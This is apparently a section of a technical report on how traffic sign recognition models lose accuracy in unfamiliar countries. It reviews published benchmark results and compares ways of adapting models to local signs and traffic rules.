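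Zhao and colleagues report Top-1 accuracy and macro scores for the ordinary test, but only Top-1 accuracy for the individual holdout targets. When they average across the ten targets, they weight each dataset by its number of test images, so larger datasets count for more. For anyone planning for Slovenia, the Slovenian result is therefore more useful than the average.

### A control from the home country

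A low score in Slovenia may only mean that the images are hard, so the developer also needs to make the comparison introduced earlier by testing the foreign-trained model in the country where it was trained, and training and testing a second model in Slovenia. Testing the Slovenian model in the first model's country would show whether the score drops equally in both directions.

CRTS doesn't provide such a control. Zhao and colleagues tested their models only on the eight datasets they hadn't used for training, so the drop from home to abroad is unknown. TS-1M has an ordinary test without a holdout, but the published score covers all its sources together. There is no matching run for each target with the local training images put back, so the developer would have to do one, using the same categories, number of training images per category and test images.

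Matching the numbers doesn't remove differences between cameras. The best solution is to drive one car with one camera on both sides of a border. Ireland and Northern Ireland would suit this well, because the landscape, weather and traffic are similar but the warning signs and speed units differ.

A small team can collect a local set of sign images. For *Traffic Signs Mapping in Cambodia with Deep Learning and GNSS*, Ratitya and Tokunaga fixed a consumer action camera to the roof of a car and labelled 10,200 signs in 2,700 images. They annotated 48 types of sign but trained their classifier on only 26, to avoid categories with too few examples. The system reports the others as "Not Recognised Sign". A border test should keep the 22 rarer types, because they show how the system handles signs it wasn't trained on.

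## How sign recognition models have performed in unfamiliar countries

In one published test, a model that had never trained on American signs recognised 21% of them. In another, a model of the same type, also trained without images from the United States, recognised 91%. Both results come from the same research group in Guangzhou. The models had trained on very different collections of foreign signs, which probably explains most of the gap.

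### Training on two countries

Zhao and colleagues trained models on signs from two countries and tested them on eight other datasets. One model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Another was TSCLIP, a version of CLIP that the team fine-tuned on the same signs. The table shows Top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test images | ResNet-50, trained on China and Slovenia | TSCLIP, same training | ResNet-50, trained on Russia and US | TSCLIP, same training |
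|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 74.4 | 78.7 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Iran | 67.8 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 90.0 |
| India | 64.5 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 83.2 |
| Germany | 60.0 | 87.1 | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| Many countries (MTSD) | 45.5 | 67.5 | 56.8 | 76.2 |
| Turkey | 33.1 | 72.3 | 42.4 | 76.2 |
| Russia | 57.1 | 81.1 | In training | In training |
| United States | 21.2 | 53.7 | In training | In training |
| China | In training | In training | 72.1 | 94.4 |
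| Slovenia | In training | In training | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Published average | 51.9 | 77.0 | 65.2 | 81.4 |

With Chinese and Slovenian training images, Swin-T did best of the six ordinary image models, averaging 61.1%. CLIP with standard fine-tuning averaged 72.3%, so about four-fifths of TSCLIP's 25-point lead over ResNet-50 came from starting with CLIP, and the rest from the team's own method. The lead varied a lot by country, and in Belgium CLIP with standard fine-tuning scored 73.7%, slightly less than ResNet-50.

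The published averages for models trained on Russian and American data seem to contain a mistake. The team weighted each country's score by its number of test images, and the averages for the Chinese and Slovenian training pair match this method. The Russian and American averages match only if each country is given the image count of the country in the same column of the earlier table. Belgium, which has 4,194 images, is then weighted as if it had Russia's 56,138. With the correct counts, ResNet-50 averages 61.6% instead of 65.2%, and TSCLIP averages 85.1% instead of 81.4%.

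Even the corrected averages don't show that Russia and the US make a better training pair than China and Slovenia, because the two pairs were tested on different sets of countries. On the six test sets used in both experiments, ResNet-50's simple average accuracy was 57.5% after training on China and Slovenia and 59.6% after training on Russia and the US. That gain is small given that the Russia and US pair had four times as many training images (71,531 against 17,781), and accuracy fell in Belgium, Iran and India.

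### Training on most of the world

The next table shows Top-1 accuracy, in percent, for three of the 19 models in the TS-1M holdouts. In these holdouts, Zhao and colleagues removed only the target dataset and its region from a worldwide training pool. ConvNeXt is a newer image classifier than ResNet-50, and both learned without text.

| Held-out target | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
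| Belgium | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Germany | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Russia | 93.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| China | 92.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Iran | 91.4 | 91.9 | 94.5 |
| United States | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Turkey | 90.2 | 93.0 | 97.7 |
| Many countries (MTSD) | 85.0 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| Slovenia | 85.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Poland | 84.6 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Average, weighted by images | 89.0 | 91.4 | 93.5 |

Every model averaged at least 87.6%. CLIP scored highest on nine of the ten targets. SimCLR, a model first trained on unlabelled images, scored highest on the other target, Germany, with 95.0%.

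An average over ten targets is a poor basis for choosing a model for one country. A developer expanding to Slovenia would gain 8 points by replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt, but only another 1.4 by moving from ConvNeXt to CLIP. In Poland, ConvNeXt would add only 1.6 points and CLIP a further 11.

In the holdout tests, CLIP still mislabeled about one sign in 15 on average. On the ordinary TS-1M test, without a holdout, CLIP scored 95.3% and ResNet-50 scored 92.6%. These scores are 1.8 and 3.6 points above their holdout averages, though the test images differ.

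### Why the two studies can't be compared directly

The 37-point difference between the two ResNet-50 averages cannot be attributed to varied training data alone, because TS-1M also has far more training images, keeps images from the target country's neighbours in the training set, and uses 454 categories instead of 46. The different categories change both the difficulty of the test and the signs in it.

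More varied data is probably the main reason for the higher scores, because ResNet-50 improved so much despite having ten times as many categories to distinguish. Neither study tested this by adding countries and changing nothing else.

The best version of CLIP beat ResNet-50 by 25 points in the TSCLIP study, after training on signs from China and Slovenia, but by only 4.5 points in TS-1M, where ResNet-50 made far fewer errors. CLIP made 52% fewer errors than ResNet-50 in the earlier study and 41% fewer in the later one, so good pretraining seems to help even when the training data is broad.

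It is less clear that the text in CLIP's pretraining explains its results. TS-1M includes three other models that learned from images and text together. BLIP and BLIP-2 each averaged 90.0% and LLaVA averaged 90.4%, all below ConvNeXt. LLaVA, which uses an image encoder from CLIP, came close to CLIP's scores in Poland and Turkey, while BLIP stayed near ResNet-50's. This suggests that CLIP's image encoder, which learned from a huge range of web photographs, matters more than matching signs to words. Zhao and colleagues also warn against crediting the link between images and text alone, since the models differ in architecture, pretraining data and method of adaptation.

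### Small design changes between Austria and Germany

A much better-controlled experiment changed only the symbols on the signs. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) used the current Austrian designs, the current German designs and a proposed new Austrian set meant to be easier for people to read. The designs covered 24 categories of sign, of which 18 were prohibitions and 6 were warnings.

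The team cut 14 signs out of photographs of Austrian motorways and replaced the symbol on each with the symbols from all three sets. They then made the images harder to read by adding blur, noise or rain and lowering the resolution. They applied the same changes to each set, so an Austrian test image and its German counterpart had the same background, light and raindrops. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, for the better of the two network types they tried.

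| Training designs | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on new Austrian | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.9 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| New Austrian | Not tested | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| German | 82.0 | 77.4 | 98.9 |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.7 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| All three | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

When the networks were tested on the design they had trained on, their accuracy did not differ significantly between designs. The losses of 15 to 23 points on other designs therefore come almost entirely from the unfamiliar symbols rather than harder test images. Austria and Germany both follow the Vienna Convention, and a driver from one would immediately recognise most of these signs in the other.

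When the German-trained model read current Austrian signs, the four worst of the 24 categories accounted for about 60% of its errors. It got only 1.1% of the "no lorries with trailers" signs right and labelled 88% of them "no lorries". Its accuracy averaged 82%, but it misread several types of sign most of the time and read many others almost perfectly.

The errors are also hard to predict by eye. Maletzky and colleagues thought the new Austrian symbols looked more like the German ones than the current Austrian symbols did, yet the German-trained model did worse on the new ones. They had no explanation for this, but they found that the networks often relied on one part of a symbol, such as the front of the lorry, which may be missing from another country's version. A developer who matches two countries' signs by looking at drawings should therefore test even the pairs that seem identical.

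The size of the loss may not carry over to real roads. All the round test signs came from one photograph and its mirror image, and so did all the triangular ones. The networks were small and were trained on only one or a few designs, whereas a commercial system would probably be trained on signs from many countries. The team also had to make up German versions of four sign categories. They copied one directly from Austria, which would make transfer between the two countries' current designs look slightly better than it is.

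### Five European countries

In *Performanse konvolucijskih neuronskih mreža na prometnim znakovima zemalja Europe*, a master's thesis at the University of Pula in Croatia, Mažar (2023) trained a separate small network on real images from each of five countries and tested each network on all five. The experiment used eight sign categories that the countries share. The table shows accuracy in percent.

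| Training country (images) | Germany | Croatia | Belgium | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (10,921) | 99.1 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Croatia (1,512) | 89.0 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
| Belgium (869) | 79.4 | 80.3 | 99.4 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| France (294) | 60.1 | 76.3 | 84.8 | 99.2 | 72.3 |
| Sweden (1,170) | 66.4 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 98.8 |

The thesis's table swaps the French and Swedish results for the German-trained model. The score it lists for France, 0.853414, matches 425 correct answers out of Sweden's 498 test images, but no whole number of correct answers out of France's 122 images gives that score. The graphs in the thesis match the order shown here. The other scores fit the stated test sets, apart from a couple of apparent typing errors.

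The figures are mostly sound, but they don't isolate the effect of the country. The German training set is 37 times the size of the French one, and training on it gave the best results abroad. When Mažar enlarged the French set with altered copies of its images, accuracy in Germany rose from 60.1% to 67.7% with no German signs added, so part of the original loss came from too little variety in the French training images.

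The Swedish training set is four times as large as the French one, yet the Swedish-trained model did worse abroad on average than the French-trained model. Sweden's yellow backgrounds on warning and prohibition signs could explain this, since the other countries mostly use white. The German- and Croatian-trained models also had their lowest scores in Sweden. But differences in cameras could have the same effect, and the thesis doesn't test the background colour separately.

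The test is also fairly easy. It has only eight categories, so random guessing would be right one time in eight. The speed limit category contains 25 km/h signs for Belgium and 30 km/h signs for the other countries, so a model that mistook the Belgian sign for a 30 km/h sign would still be marked correct.

### Does crossing between the two systems hurt more?

Sign recognition models seem likely to lose more accuracy when moved between a country with Convention designs and the United States than between two Convention countries. The strongest support comes from the TSCLIP models trained on signs from China and Slovenia. China uses many Convention designs, so the training data included few if any American ones. Both ResNet-50 and TSCLIP scored lowest in the United States.

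A lack of American-style signs in the training data seems to explain the fall to 21.2% better than poor American images do, because ResNet-50 scored 90.7% on images from the same source in TS-1M. The studies use different categories, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Other results don't fit the claim. Turkey is a party to the Convention, yet ResNet-50 scored 33.1% there after training on China and Slovenia, far below its 60.0% in Germany. It also scored lowest in Turkey after training on Russia and the US. The same type of model scored 90.2% on Turkish signs in TS-1M, so hard-to-read signs don't fully explain the poor results. Differences in how the Turkish set was labelled or photographed may be the cause, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

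In TS-1M, ResNet-50 did better in the United States than in Poland or Slovenia, although both follow the Convention and the training pool included many countries similar to them. Mažar's French-trained model lost 39 points in Germany, even though France and Germany both follow the Convention.

Some of these comparisons don't properly test the claim. The TSCLIP models trained on Russia and the US had learned both systems before the test. In TS-1M, the models may have learned American designs from Canadian signs or from those of other countries that use yellow diamonds. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a model is likely to do very badly on a system it has seen almost nothing of, but that once the training data includes both systems, a country's system is a poor predictor of how well the model will do there.

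### Four ways to misread a foreign sign

An accuracy score combines errors with different causes. In the simplest case, a sign has a familiar meaning but a new design. No-overtaking signs in China and the United States, for example, look different from those in most other countries in the TSCLIP study.

A model can identify the country correctly and still be wrong about what its signs look like. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving knowledge in six countries, describes how the vision-language model InternVL3 answered a question about school warning signs in four of them. It identified Japan from the writing, the UK from the street layout, India from the auto-rickshaws and China from the number plates. It then treated the sign as a yellow diamond in all four, which is right only in Japan. This is a single case from a multiple-choice test.

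Foreign wording is a second cause. The stop signs in the TSCLIP data carry local text in countries including China, Iran, India and Turkey. Neither of the large studies reports how often models misread stop signs abroad, so it's hard to say how much the wording matters. It is probably not the main problem for common signs, since most have no words. After training on signs from China and Slovenia, ResNet-50 did better on Iranian signs than on German ones, despite the Persian script.

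A third kind of error happens when a local sign looks more like the wrong category than the right one. The Austrian trailer sign is one example. In a more worrying example from the same study, the model labelled 93% of the proposed new Austrian "children" warnings as "cyclist crossing" after training on both current designs. A car might slow down for either sign, but it would be checking for bicycles at a crossing when a child could run out anywhere along the street.

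These errors are also consistent, so seeing the sign in many frames won't necessarily help.

A model can also mislabel a sign that belongs to none of its categories. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested Edge-TSR, a system for small in-car computers that recognizes 41 categories of sign and can label others "unknown". It correctly labelled a large blue direction board in an unfamiliar format "unknown", with 91% confidence. But it classified another board outside its categories as "direction" with high confidence, apparently because the board had the same blue background and white text as signs in that category, and similar proportions.

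Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably catch this mistake, because the system gave the wrong answer a high confidence score. Edge-TSR also combines its answers over time to stop the label from flickering, and *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that this would keep the wrong label in place over the following frames. The examples come from six selected images, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

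The TSCLIP scores don't measure this failure because they cover only shared categories, but TS-1M may include a version of it by accident. If only Polish images contained a certain sign, removing Poland from the training data would leave that sign's category with no examples. This could explain part of ResNet-50's low score in Poland, but checking would require results for each category.

### Finding signs in full scenes

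All these accuracy figures are for images already cropped to the sign. There is much less evidence on whether a system would find the signs in a new country. Maletzky and colleagues didn't test detection because they expected a new symbol to make little difference to a detector as long as the sign kept its shape. That is reasonable between Austria and Germany, but it doesn't apply to a move from a country with triangular warning signs to one with diamond-shaped ones.

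*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study and comes from Qualcomm, which makes chips and software for cars. It combined a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Signs are flat plates with a reflective coating, so they reflect laser light strongly whatever their colour or symbol. A detector that uses these reflections should depend less on one country's designs.

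The team first tried a detector that located signs directly in three dimensions, but it didn't work well at long range. Beyond 100 metres, only a few laser points land on a sign, and small alignment errors separate those points from the sign in the camera image. An error of half a degree moves a sign 200 metres away by 1.7 metres, more than the width of most signs. The team then switched to finding signs in the camera image, with the laser's distance and brightness measurements as extra input.

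The company's data contains 142 million labelled objects and more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries. On 221,068 test sequences, the system missed 0.49% of the signs that people had marked. This is strong evidence that one detector can cover many sign designs, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a new country, because the test used places that the company's data already covers. The data is also private, so other researchers can't remove a country from it and repeat the test.

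The 0.49% figure counts only missed signs, not false alarms or signs that the system found but misnamed. CLIP named 93.5% of signs correctly on average in the TS-1M holdouts. If a system found 99.5% of the signs in a new country and named those as accurately as CLIP did, it would correctly read 93.0% of all the signs, and nearly all its errors would come from naming. Less accurate crops from the detector would lower the 93.0%.

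Zhao and colleagues tested their TS-1M models on the road, using a car to map 34 signs along a 1.4-kilometre university route. The trial showed that sign labels and positions can be added to a map, but it covered only one campus, so it can't show how the system would perform in another country.

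## Adapting a sign recognition model to a new country

A developer can adapt a sign recognition model using thousands of labelled local photographs, a few examples of each sign, or only the drawings in the official manual. Methods that need less local data are cheaper and quicker, but usually less accurate.

### Fine-tuning on local photographs

Fine-tuning starts with an existing model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, and adjusts them to reduce errors on images from the new country. The model keeps much of what it learned, such as how to pick out rings and digits, so it needs fewer local images than a model trained from scratch.

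The starting model matters a lot. Ertler and colleagues trained a system on the Chinese dataset TT100K, with and without first training it on Mapillary's worldwide signs. The table shows mean average precision (mAP), in percent, for the combined task of finding and naming signs.

| Earlier training on worldwide signs | All signs | Signs under about 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 83.9 |
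| Detector only | 93.4 | 88.2 |
| Detector and classifier | 95.7 | 91.3 |

The detector pre-trained on worldwide images also needed only half as many passes through the Chinese images. But Mapillary's Asian images may include some Chinese signs. Both versions trained on the full Chinese training set, so the experiment doesn't show how much pre-training would help a developer with a few hundred local images.

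Labelling the images is likely to cost more than training the model. In the TS-1M study, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a million images using four data-centre GPUs. Each pass took about nine minutes, and all 20 took three hours. LLaVA, a much larger model, took almost 12 hours per pass, or about ten days in total.

Ertler and colleagues added more than 84,000 labels without more manual work. They worked out the camera positions of neighbouring photographs, matched the signs that appeared in several of them, and copied the label from one photograph to the others. The extra labels raised average accuracy per category by only 0.6 points, but by 1 to 4 points for the rarest categories. A developer could do the same with video from a car driving past each sign, as long as all the copies stay in the training set.

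### Why fine-tuning can cost accuracy elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on images from a new country can cause errors in the original one, because the model uses the same weights in both and the training measures only errors on the new images. For example, Irish images contain no priority-road signs. If a developer fine-tunes a German model on Irish images alone, training penalizes every priority-road prediction, so the model may eventually stop predicting that sign in Germany too.

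The simplest protection is to include images from the original country in the new training. In the synthetic test by Maletzky and colleagues, training on Austrian and German designs together lowered the score on each by only 0.2 points, though the drop could be larger on real roads. A developer who bought a finished model may not have its training images.

Another option is to train only a new final layer and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the TSCLIP study, Zhao and colleagues tried this with CLIP, using Chinese and Slovenian signs. Average accuracy on the eight other datasets was 22.2%, compared with 19.6% for CLIP with no sign training and 72.3% when they adjusted all the weights. CLIP's original features were evidently too general to tell signs apart, though a model that already recognizes signs well might need less change.

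Full fine-tuning improved CLIP's accuracy over the original model on all eight foreign datasets. The risk of losing accuracy is greater for a model that already works well in several countries, because its accuracy starts higher.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging mixes the model from before fine-tuning with the one from after it. For each weight, the developer calculates:

new = b × original + (1 − b) × fine-tuned

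The number b is the original model's share of the result, so b = 0 gives the fine-tuned model and b = 1 gives the original.

In a toy example, a model scores a sign using two weights, one for a triangle and one for a yellow diamond, and classifies it as a warning if the score is above 1. The original model comes from Germany, and the developer has fine-tuned it on Irish signs.

| | Triangle score | Diamond score | Result |
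|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.2 | Misses diamonds |
| Fine-tuned | 0.8 | 2.4 | Misses triangles |
| Mixed, b = 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.52 | Recognises both |
| Mixed, b = 0.8 | 1.76 | 0.64 | Misses diamonds |

For the triangle, b = 0.4 gives 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. Any b between about 0.17 and 0.63 would work here. Real networks are far more complicated, so there may be no value that works for both countries, and the developer has to test several to find out. The mixed model is the same size as the original and runs just as fast.

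The usual method mixes the weights once, after fine-tuning. TSCLIP instead mixes the original CLIP weights back in after every pass through the training data, then continues training from the result. This lets later passes correct any damage from the mixing.

TSCLIP also changes b during training. In the best version, b is a number between 0.1 and 0.2 multiplied by one plus the ratio of the current training error to the original model's error. This makes b about 0.4 if the two errors are equal at the start, and 0.11 if the training error has fallen to a tenth of the original model's by the end. Without the scaling factor of 5 that keeps b this low, b could start at about 2, more than the whole original model, and accuracy fell.

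Zhao and colleagues added the parts of TSCLIP one at a time, after training on signs from China and Slovenia. The table shows average accuracy on the other eight datasets.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixing once, after training | 73.75 |
| With descriptions of the scene in the text labels | 74.10 |
| With descriptions of the traffic rule instead | 74.12 |
| With both descriptions | 74.55 |
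| With mixing after every pass as well | 75.67 |
| With a changing b as well | 76.83 |

About three-quarters of the 3.08-point gain came from the new way of mixing. The effect of the descriptions is less certain, because adding either one alone changed accuracy by less than the difference between two of the paper's results for the same version. The main results list the version in the first row at 74.42%, which is 0.67 points higher than in that row, although the settings were supposed to be the same.

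Averaging once raised overall mean accuracy by about two points over ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 66.4% in Turkey and from 73.7% to 70.6% in Belgium. TSCLIP beat ordinary fine-tuning on all eight datasets. Its lead was smaller after training on data from Russia and the United States, with mean accuracy of 85.1% against 83.0% when calculated with the correct image counts.

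These scores exclude the two countries in each training set, so they don't show how much accuracy TSCLIP loses in those countries. The experiments also used general-purpose CLIP as the original model, whereas a developer entering a new country would probably want to mix in the existing home-country sign model, which could work better or worse. Mixing also requires two networks with the same structure. If an ordinary classifier gets an extra output for a new sign, the original model has no weights to mix in for that output. CLIP avoids this problem because its categories are pieces of text.

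### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot methods are for developers who have only a handful of labelled examples per sign. Rahman, Asad and colleagues (2024), in *FUSED-Net*, tested one on 15 types of Bangladeshi sign. They took a standard detector already trained to detect everyday objects and trained it further on 14,416 images of signs from Germany, Slovenia and the United States. They call this merged dataset MTSD, a name Mapillary also uses for a different dataset.

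The team then trained all the detector's layers on one, three, five or ten examples of each Bangladeshi sign. They added copies of each example with altered brightness, contrast and colour. They also changed the classifier to compare only the direction of the vectors that represent each sign, so that examples of the same sign would vary less.

The table shows mAP in percent. This version of mAP requires tighter boxes than Mapillary's, so the scores can't be compared with those for China.

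| Version | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 10.4 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 38.6 |
| With the three changes to local training | 13.0 | 22.2 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| With foreign signs as well | 26.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.4 |

Training first on foreign signs helped far more than the other changes combined. With this training, three local examples per sign gave a slightly better result than ten without it. FUSED-Net beat every other method in the comparison, but when it wasn't trained on foreign signs, its score with ten examples was slightly below the 45.5 of YOLOv8, an ordinary fast detector.

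Bangladeshi signs have red borders and symbols like those in the German and Slovenian data, which probably made training on that data more useful. The same training might help less in a country whose signs look very different.

Even with ten examples, the system is far from ready to control a car. Its precision was 0.54 and its recall 0.63, so nearly half of its detections were wrong and it missed more than a third of the signs. Results also depend on which examples the developer picks. The score for the 60 km/h limit was 54 with one example, 33 with three and 68 with five.

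Signs that differ only in direction were among the hardest to recognise. With ten examples, "sharp bend to the right" scored 33, while "narrow bridge" scored 78. Rahman and colleagues tried mirroring the images to get more examples, but this worked less well than changing the colours alone. A mirrored bend sign needs a different label, as does a mirrored traffic-light arrow. Strong colour changes could also mislead the model in countries where the background colour carries meaning.

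### Making training images from official drawings

If a sign is too new or rare to have been photographed, the developer can make training images from its official drawing. Maletzky and colleagues measured the colours and viewing angle of each sign in their photographs so that a program could insert any drawing with the same tint and tilt. They then turned 14 images for each category into 3,500 by varying the resolution and the amount of damage.

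This can prepare a model before the first new sign goes up. Training on all levels of damage together, rather than separately, also made the models more robust to the worst images but slightly worse on the clearest ones.

The models' accuracy of about 99% on familiar designs was measured on synthetic images, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be on real roads. Real signs have faded paint, stickers and dents that the program may not imitate, and a model could learn flaws in the inserted drawings that don't appear in photographs. The drawings also need to vary, because a model trained only on speed limit signs that say "50", as in the images that Sieverts and colleagues generated, can learn to recognize the sign without reading the number.

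Synthetic images can also help to label real ones. Ertler and colleagues resized, rotated and skewed drawings of signs, then placed them on random backgrounds to train the network that suggested matches to Mapillary's annotators.

### Recognising signs from their names or descriptions

Zero-shot recognition needs no labelled local images. CLIP, for example, converts the picture and the text for each category into vectors, then selects the text whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Adding a sign therefore only requires writing a new line of text.

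In the TS-1M study, Zhao and colleagues tested three vision-language models this way on 454 categories, before any training on signs. They used the category names either alone or with a description of the scene and the traffic rule. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Names alone | Names and full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| LLaVA | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| BLIP | 14.3 | 17.5 |

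Random guessing would score about 0.2%, so the models recognise some signs, but far too few for driving. LLaVA's score may be slightly too low, because the test matches its written answers against the official category names, and a correct answer worded differently could count as wrong.

Adding descriptions can also lower accuracy. After fine-tuning on names alone, CLIP was about 95% accurate and LLaVA 94%, but adding full descriptions only at test time cut this to 67% for CLIP and 84% for LLaVA. When fine-tuning also included the descriptions, all three models did slightly better than with names alone, and LLaVA reached 97%. A developer who wants to add descriptions for a new country should therefore include them in the training, or at least retest the model with them.

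### Comparing a sign with its official drawing

The drawings in a manual can also help a zero-shot model. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*, describe a method called CdMT, which uses a large vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It works like this:

1. A separate program finds the sign in the road image and cuts it out.
2. The vision-language model receives the whole road image and the coordinates of the sign. It describes the scene and suggests ten possible categories.
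3. The model also receives the official drawing for every category and describes its shape, colours and layout in words.
4. An expert picks out pairs of similar signs, and the model describes the differences between them.
5. The model receives the cut-out sign with all these descriptions. It considers the scene and the suggested categories, compares the sign with the descriptions of the drawings, and checks the differences between similar signs before it answers.

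The third and fourth steps happen only once per country. Gan and colleagues use written descriptions because a photograph can differ from a drawing in colour, angle and sharpness, which makes comparing the images directly unreliable. A description such as "white upward arrow on a blue square" can fit both.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The CLIP and GPT-4o columns are for the models without CdMT, and the fourth column adds only the descriptions of the drawings.

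| Test images | CLIP | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with drawing descriptions | GPT-4o with full CdMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24 | 89 | 92 | 93 |
| Belgium | 20 | 83 | 86 | 88 |
| China | 29 | 74 | 93 | 97 |
| Sapporo, Japan | 27 | 57 | 86 | 89 |
| Yokohama, Japan | 14 | 49 | 82 | 85 |

The drawing descriptions provide most of the gain. The scene description adds little when the other descriptions are included. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 3 points in Yokohama, by 1 point in China and not at all in Sapporo. A scene description without the coordinates and suggested categories was worse than none, reducing accuracy in Sapporo from 89% to 80%.

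The Japanese results are the most convincing because the two Japanese datasets are private, while GPT-4o may have been trained on the public German, Belgian and Chinese ones. On its own, GPT-4o misclassified a Japanese sign ending a speed limit as a speed limit sign, and CdMT corrected the error.

The tests were still fairly easy in other ways, since all the images were taken in sunny weather and the team used only random subsets of the public datasets. CdMT also failed on some very blurred signs. Having an expert choose the similar pairs may be impractical for a country with hundreds of signs.

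CdMT takes 1.2 seconds per sign with GPT-4o, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time. It might be more useful for labelling recorded images. People could then check the labels and use them to train a faster model.

### Why the zero-shot scores differ so much

CdMT scored 85% to 97% and the TS-1M models scored 7% to 18%, but on very different tests. The TS-1M models had to choose among 454 categories from around the world, and they were given descriptions of scenes and rules, which may include little about what the local sign looks like. CdMT chose among the categories of one dataset, 43 in the German case, and was given descriptions of that country's own sign drawings.

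Given only names, LLaVA-1.5 scored 10.6% on TS-1M but 32% on the German signs in Gan and colleagues' test. CdMT raised the German score to 55%, still far below the 89% that GPT-4o got without any help. The choice of model and the easier test therefore both account for much of the gap.

Neither study covers the newest large models. The largest model in the TS-1M zero-shot test was LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the strongest in the CdMT test was GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better, since moving from GPT-4V to the newer GPT-4o raised accuracy without CdMT from 32% to 57% in Sapporo and from 22% to 49% in Yokohama. A developer should test a current model before ruling out zero-shot recognition.

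### Which method to use

The best method depends on what is new about the sign. The table assumes the developer starts with a model pre-trained on worldwide data.

| Problem | Where to start | What to add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar message in a new design | Synthetic images from the new drawing, mixed with home images | Local photographs for fine-tuning | The model relies on details that real signs lack |
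| New category | Drawing descriptions, to find and label the first examples | Few-shot training, then fine-tuning as examples accumulate | Similar home signs get the new label |
| Rare sign | Photographs of the same design from other countries | Labels copied between video frames, and synthetic images | There are too few real examples for a reliable test |

The type of model also affects accuracy on rare signs. In TS-1M, Zhao and colleagues tested categories with fewer than 40 test images each, and so fewer than about 180 training images. CLIP was 92.9% accurate on these categories after fine-tuning, compared with 87.8% for ConvNeXt and 83.8% for ResNet-50.

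When a familiar sign design has a different meaning in the new country, the table of national rules needs to change, because none of these methods corrects the meaning.

### Checking that home accuracy survives

Before adapting the model, the developer should set aside a group of images from the home country and record the original model's prediction for each one. After adaptation, the developer should run the new model on the same images and compare the results. The set should include every home-country sign category, especially those that the new country doesn't use, because fine-tuning on the new country's images does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognize them.

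An adapted model can make many new errors even if its overall accuracy barely changes. If the original model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly and the adapted one 9,490, accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. But the adapted model could have misclassified 150 images that the original got right, while correcting 140 of the original's errors. If most of those 150 images show no-entry signs, the adapted model is more dangerous. The developer should check every sign that went from right to wrong and set a separate limit for the most serious confusions.

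Weight averaging needs two sets of home images and two from the new country. The developer can use one set from each country to choose b and the other two sets for the final test, since a value of b that happens to suit the first images may do worse on others.

If accuracy on home-country signs falls too far, the developer can add more home images to the training data or raise b. Keeping a separate model for each country would leave the home model unchanged, but the car would have to switch models as it crosses the border.

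## Knowing which country's meaning applies

A car that keeps a separate recognition model for each country must determine when to switch models. A car with one model for all countries must still determine which country's rules apply, because some traffic-control devices look alike across countries but have different legal effects.

### One look, two meanings

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who wants to turn right at a red light. San Francisco allows the turn after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, while New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. A model that labels the light "red" is correct in both cities, but the planner also needs the city's rule to determine whether the car may turn.

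The table covers the turn that doesn't cross oncoming traffic, which is a right turn where people drive on the right and a left turn where they drive on the left. Most entries come from the rule handbooks in *GeoDrive-Bench*.

| Place | Turning on a plain red light |
|---|---|
| Most of the United States | Right, after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it |
| New York City | No, unless a sign permits it |
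| Mainland China | Right, unless a red arrow, sign or marking forbids it |
| Japan and the United Kingdom | No |
| Singapore | Left, after a full stop, only where a sign permits it |

A developer can't simply copy "right on red" from one country to another. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic.

Road markings can mislead in the same way. A white diamond on an American road marks a carpool lane, which is open only to vehicles carrying a minimum number of people. In China and Japan, it warns of a pedestrian crossing ahead. A system trained in the US might leave the lane in Tokyo when it should be slowing down, and one trained in Japan might brake needlessly on an American freeway.

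When a sign looks the same but means different things in two countries, as the disc with diagonal lines does in Germany and Ireland, a model can't get both meanings right from the image alone. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (*Learning to Drive Anywhere*, 2023) call training without location an "ill-posed problem". They add the place, g, to the image, x, so that the model learns f(x, g) instead of f(x).

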